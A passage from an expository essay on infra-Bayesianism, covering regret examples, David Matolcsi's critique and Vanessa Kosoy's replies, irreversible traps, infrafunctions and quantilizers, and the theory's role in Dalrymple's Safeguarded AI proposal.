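One very weak credal set, the hypothesis that anything may be observed, is enough to rule out this policy. The good action guarantees zero loss even under this hypothesis. The hypothesis is true of every world, including the alternating one, where the strange policy has a regret of 1 per round against it. A learner with low regret for every true hypothesis therefore can't behave this way. Existing algorithms for adversarial bandits would also avoid the mistake, so the example supports the maximin benchmark more than the rest of the theory.

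Another example shows how much depends on having the right hypotheses. Suppose that pressing a button lowers the agent's reward by 1 and has no other effect. A light gives a reward of 2 in each round when it is on, and its flashes spell out a message in Morse code. The message falsely promises that if the agent keeps pressing until a certain round, the light will then stay on for a long time. When that round comes, a new message apologizes for the lie and makes a longer promise. A Bayesian agent with an unlucky prior takes such messages as strong evidence that the promise is true, and can keep pressing for a sizeable part of its life.

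If the light is on half the time, this agent breaks even. Under the hypothesis that anything may happen, the light may never come on, so the best guarantee is zero, and breaking even meets it. The agent needs a more informative hypothesis, such as "the light is on for 50 of every 100 rounds, whatever I do". If this is true, never pressing guarantees an average of 1 per round, and a learner that keeps pressing has a regret of 1 per round. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore protected only if someone has put a suitable hypothesis in its prior.

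### Matolcsi's criticism and the replies

David Matolcsi, who wrote that technical review, spent three and a half months studying infra-Bayesianism in a fellowship under Kosoy. He published a broader, mostly critical review on the same day in February 2023. In it, he advises newcomers to try to answer the theory's questions in their own way before they spend months on its mathematics. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy thought that only three people fully understood the original articles.

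Matolcsi first gives a reason to study ideal agents. Nobody can predict a chess program's moves by inspecting its neural network, but a strong program plays roughly like minimax, the procedure that searches every line of play to the end. Minimax never loses to the scholar's mate, a beginner's trap that ends the game in four moves, so a strong program probably won't either. If advanced AI systems resemble some ideal agent, theorems about that agent might help predict their behavior in the same way.

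Matolcsi doubts that the resemblance will be close enough. The first AI systems able to defeat humanity might be about as capable as Napoleon and the weapons physicist Edward Teller combined, and also able to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed plans in response to evidence, but a theory of ideal agents would not have helped the British generals predict his next campaign or helped a schoolteacher raise him to be more peaceful. Matolcsi expects early powerful AI to be a similar collection of rough heuristics, but stranger. Kosoy guesses that the theory would still give useful insights into such systems by treating them as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents.

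Matolcsi's own technical review contains a partial answer. Learning theorists usually try to prove that every policy with low regret has some property, and such a theorem applies to messy systems as well as elegant ones. But applying it to a messy system requires showing that the system has low regret for the relevant hypotheses, and nobody knows how to do that for a large network acting in the physical world. The Napoleon argument also applies to every theory of ideal agents, including the Bayesian one. It is a reason to doubt that such theories will make AI safe in time, but it doesn't settle whether credal sets are better than single distributions.

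Matolcsi also found surprisingly few results. The early articles open with ambitious problems followed by many formulas, and Matolcsi had the impression that the formulas solved most of the problems. Matolcsi added that the output was impressive given that two people had done nearly all the work in a few years. The criticism is somewhat weaker since Kosoy's work on imprecise bandits and the 2025 regret bounds.

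Traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences, remain a problem for infra-Bayesianism. Suppose that in one possible world the left door leads to permanent bliss and the right door to permanent misery, and that in another the doors are reversed. No policy has low regret in both worlds, because the agent learns which one it is in only by choosing. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what the agent should do, and the real world is full of traps, most obviously actions that lead to death. Matolcsi notes that infra-Bayesianism doesn't try to solve this problem, but this is still a large gap in a theory meant to help with AI safety.

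One sceptic granted that no agent can hold an exact hypothesis about the world, but suspected that useful infra-Bayesian hypotheses would also have to be impossibly detailed. Suppose a household robot's hypothesis leaves people's behaviour completely open. In the worst case, someone always blocks the kitchen door, so the robot can't guarantee that it will ever clean the kitchen. Its hypothesis has to limit how often people get in its way, and perhaps include many more limits of that kind. In Kosoy's traffic-light example, by contrast, two average numbers of trips were enough to find the best setting. Nobody has yet tested in a complicated environment which case is more typical.

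Another reader objected that giving wrong predictions infinite utility in Newcomb's problem only rules out unwanted cases by hand, so the theory returns what its designer put in. Kosoy answered that the infinite utility is no longer necessary, and that such problems matter mainly as tests for agents that learn. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays a Newcomb-like game repeatedly may never reach the best reward, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner does reach it if the game is pseudocausal. A learner could also try whole policies one after another, but Kosoy considers this beside the point because it does not use regularities in the world. The reply is fair, although Kosoy acknowledged that the result describes what a learner should achieve and does not supply an efficient algorithm.

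Matolcsi's most specific objection concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's 2021 extension of the theory to agents that reason about which computations the universe is running. These agents' goals must follow a "monotonicity principle", under which an additional computation can never make things worse, so such an agent could not prefer that a mind in constant pain had never existed. Some readers considered this fatal to the extension. In 2025 Marcus Ogren published a non-monotonic version. The dispute doesn't affect the parts of infra-Bayesianism that overlap with robust MDPs.

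### Infrafunctions

Alignment researchers have also applied the theory's mathematics to an agent's goals. Appel's "Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization", dated April 2023 on LessWrong, replaces a single utility function with a set of them and scores each choice by the lowest utility that any function in the set assigns to it. Such a set, called an infrafunction, suits a designer who has only a rough idea of what the agent's goals should be.

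An infrafunction can give an agent a reason to act at random. With a single utility function, a random choice never has higher expected utility than the best plan, so an agent designed to randomize would have a reason to stop.

Suppose instead that a designer has rated an agent's 100 plans 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00. The ratings may be too high by a total of up to 0.5 across the plans, and nature decides where the errors are.

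| Policy | Average rating | Worst-case loss from errors | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top plan | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Random choice among the top 10 | 0.955 | 0.050 | 0.905 |
| Random choice among all 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

If the agent always takes the top plan, nature puts the whole error on that plan. If the agent picks at random from the top ten, nature can still put the whole error on one plan, but the agent chooses that plan only one time in ten. Any other policy would have a lower worst-case value, so the agent has no reason to remove its own randomness.

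The safety researcher Jessica Taylor had proposed this kind of agent in 2016 under the name "quantilizer". It picks at random from the best few percent of the plans that a trusted source, such as a person, might have chosen. Taylor also justified it with a bound on the worst case. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning guards against a worst case too, in which an implicit opponent changes the rewards. Infrafunctions place both methods in one framework, which a designer can use to work out how random an agent should be for other kinds of error. But practitioners were using maximum-entropy methods long before the term "infrafunction" existed.

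### Uptake in alignment plans

The most ambitious proposal associated with infra-Bayesianism comes from David Dalrymple (known online as davidad). Scientists, with help from AI, would build a formal model of the world and specify which outcomes people want to avoid. An AI system could then act only on plans that a computer has checked against the model. No such model could give a reliable probability to everything people might do, and credal sets are one way to leave those probabilities unspecified. LessWrong lists a detailed explanation of the proposal, from April 2023, under infra-Bayesianism.

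The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, later supported this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The programme is the closest that ideas of this kind have come to a large engineering effort. Even if it succeeds, it may be hard to tell how much infra-Bayesianism contributed, because computer scientists who verify software have worked with ranges of transition probabilities since the 1990s, and robust MDPs are centred on guarantees that hold for every distribution in a set. Infra-Bayesianism would deserve specific credit if the finished model relied on a prior over credal sets or on the infra-Bayesian update.

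In a 2025 discussion, one researcher suggested that any infra-Bayesian system able to compete with language models would probably be an ordinary system with a training objective modified to make it more cautious. Few of the theorems would then carry over, leaving a general pessimism about uncertainty. Kosoy replied that making language-model agents safer was not a promising route to aligned AI, and that researchers should develop a theory of agents before choosing a route. Kosoy also declined to speculate in public about rough practical versions of infra-Bayesianism, because the information might be dangerous.

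This makes the lack of practical use harder to interpret. If the theory's main author is not trying to improve current systems, the indifference of those systems' developers is weak evidence about whether it could. It also means that the theory has hardly been tested in ways that might show it to be useless. Kosoy compares the goal to information theory, which engineers can apply directly to communication systems, and thought it more likely than not that reaching it would take more than 15 years. Matolcsi expects powerful AI to come from poorly understood training methods before anyone has a theory good enough to replace them.

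Long delays are common in this field. More than 30 years passed between Satia and Lave's paper and the wide interest in robust MDPs, and even more between Scarf's newsvendor problem and modern DRO. By that standard, six years without practical use is not much evidence against infra-Bayesianism. But these comparisons include only ideas that eventually succeeded, and most theories that go unused for six years probably stay unused. An efficient algorithm that learned credal sets in an environment with many states, and outperformed a robust agent with a fixed set, would be much stronger evidence than the theory's age or its resemblance to older work.
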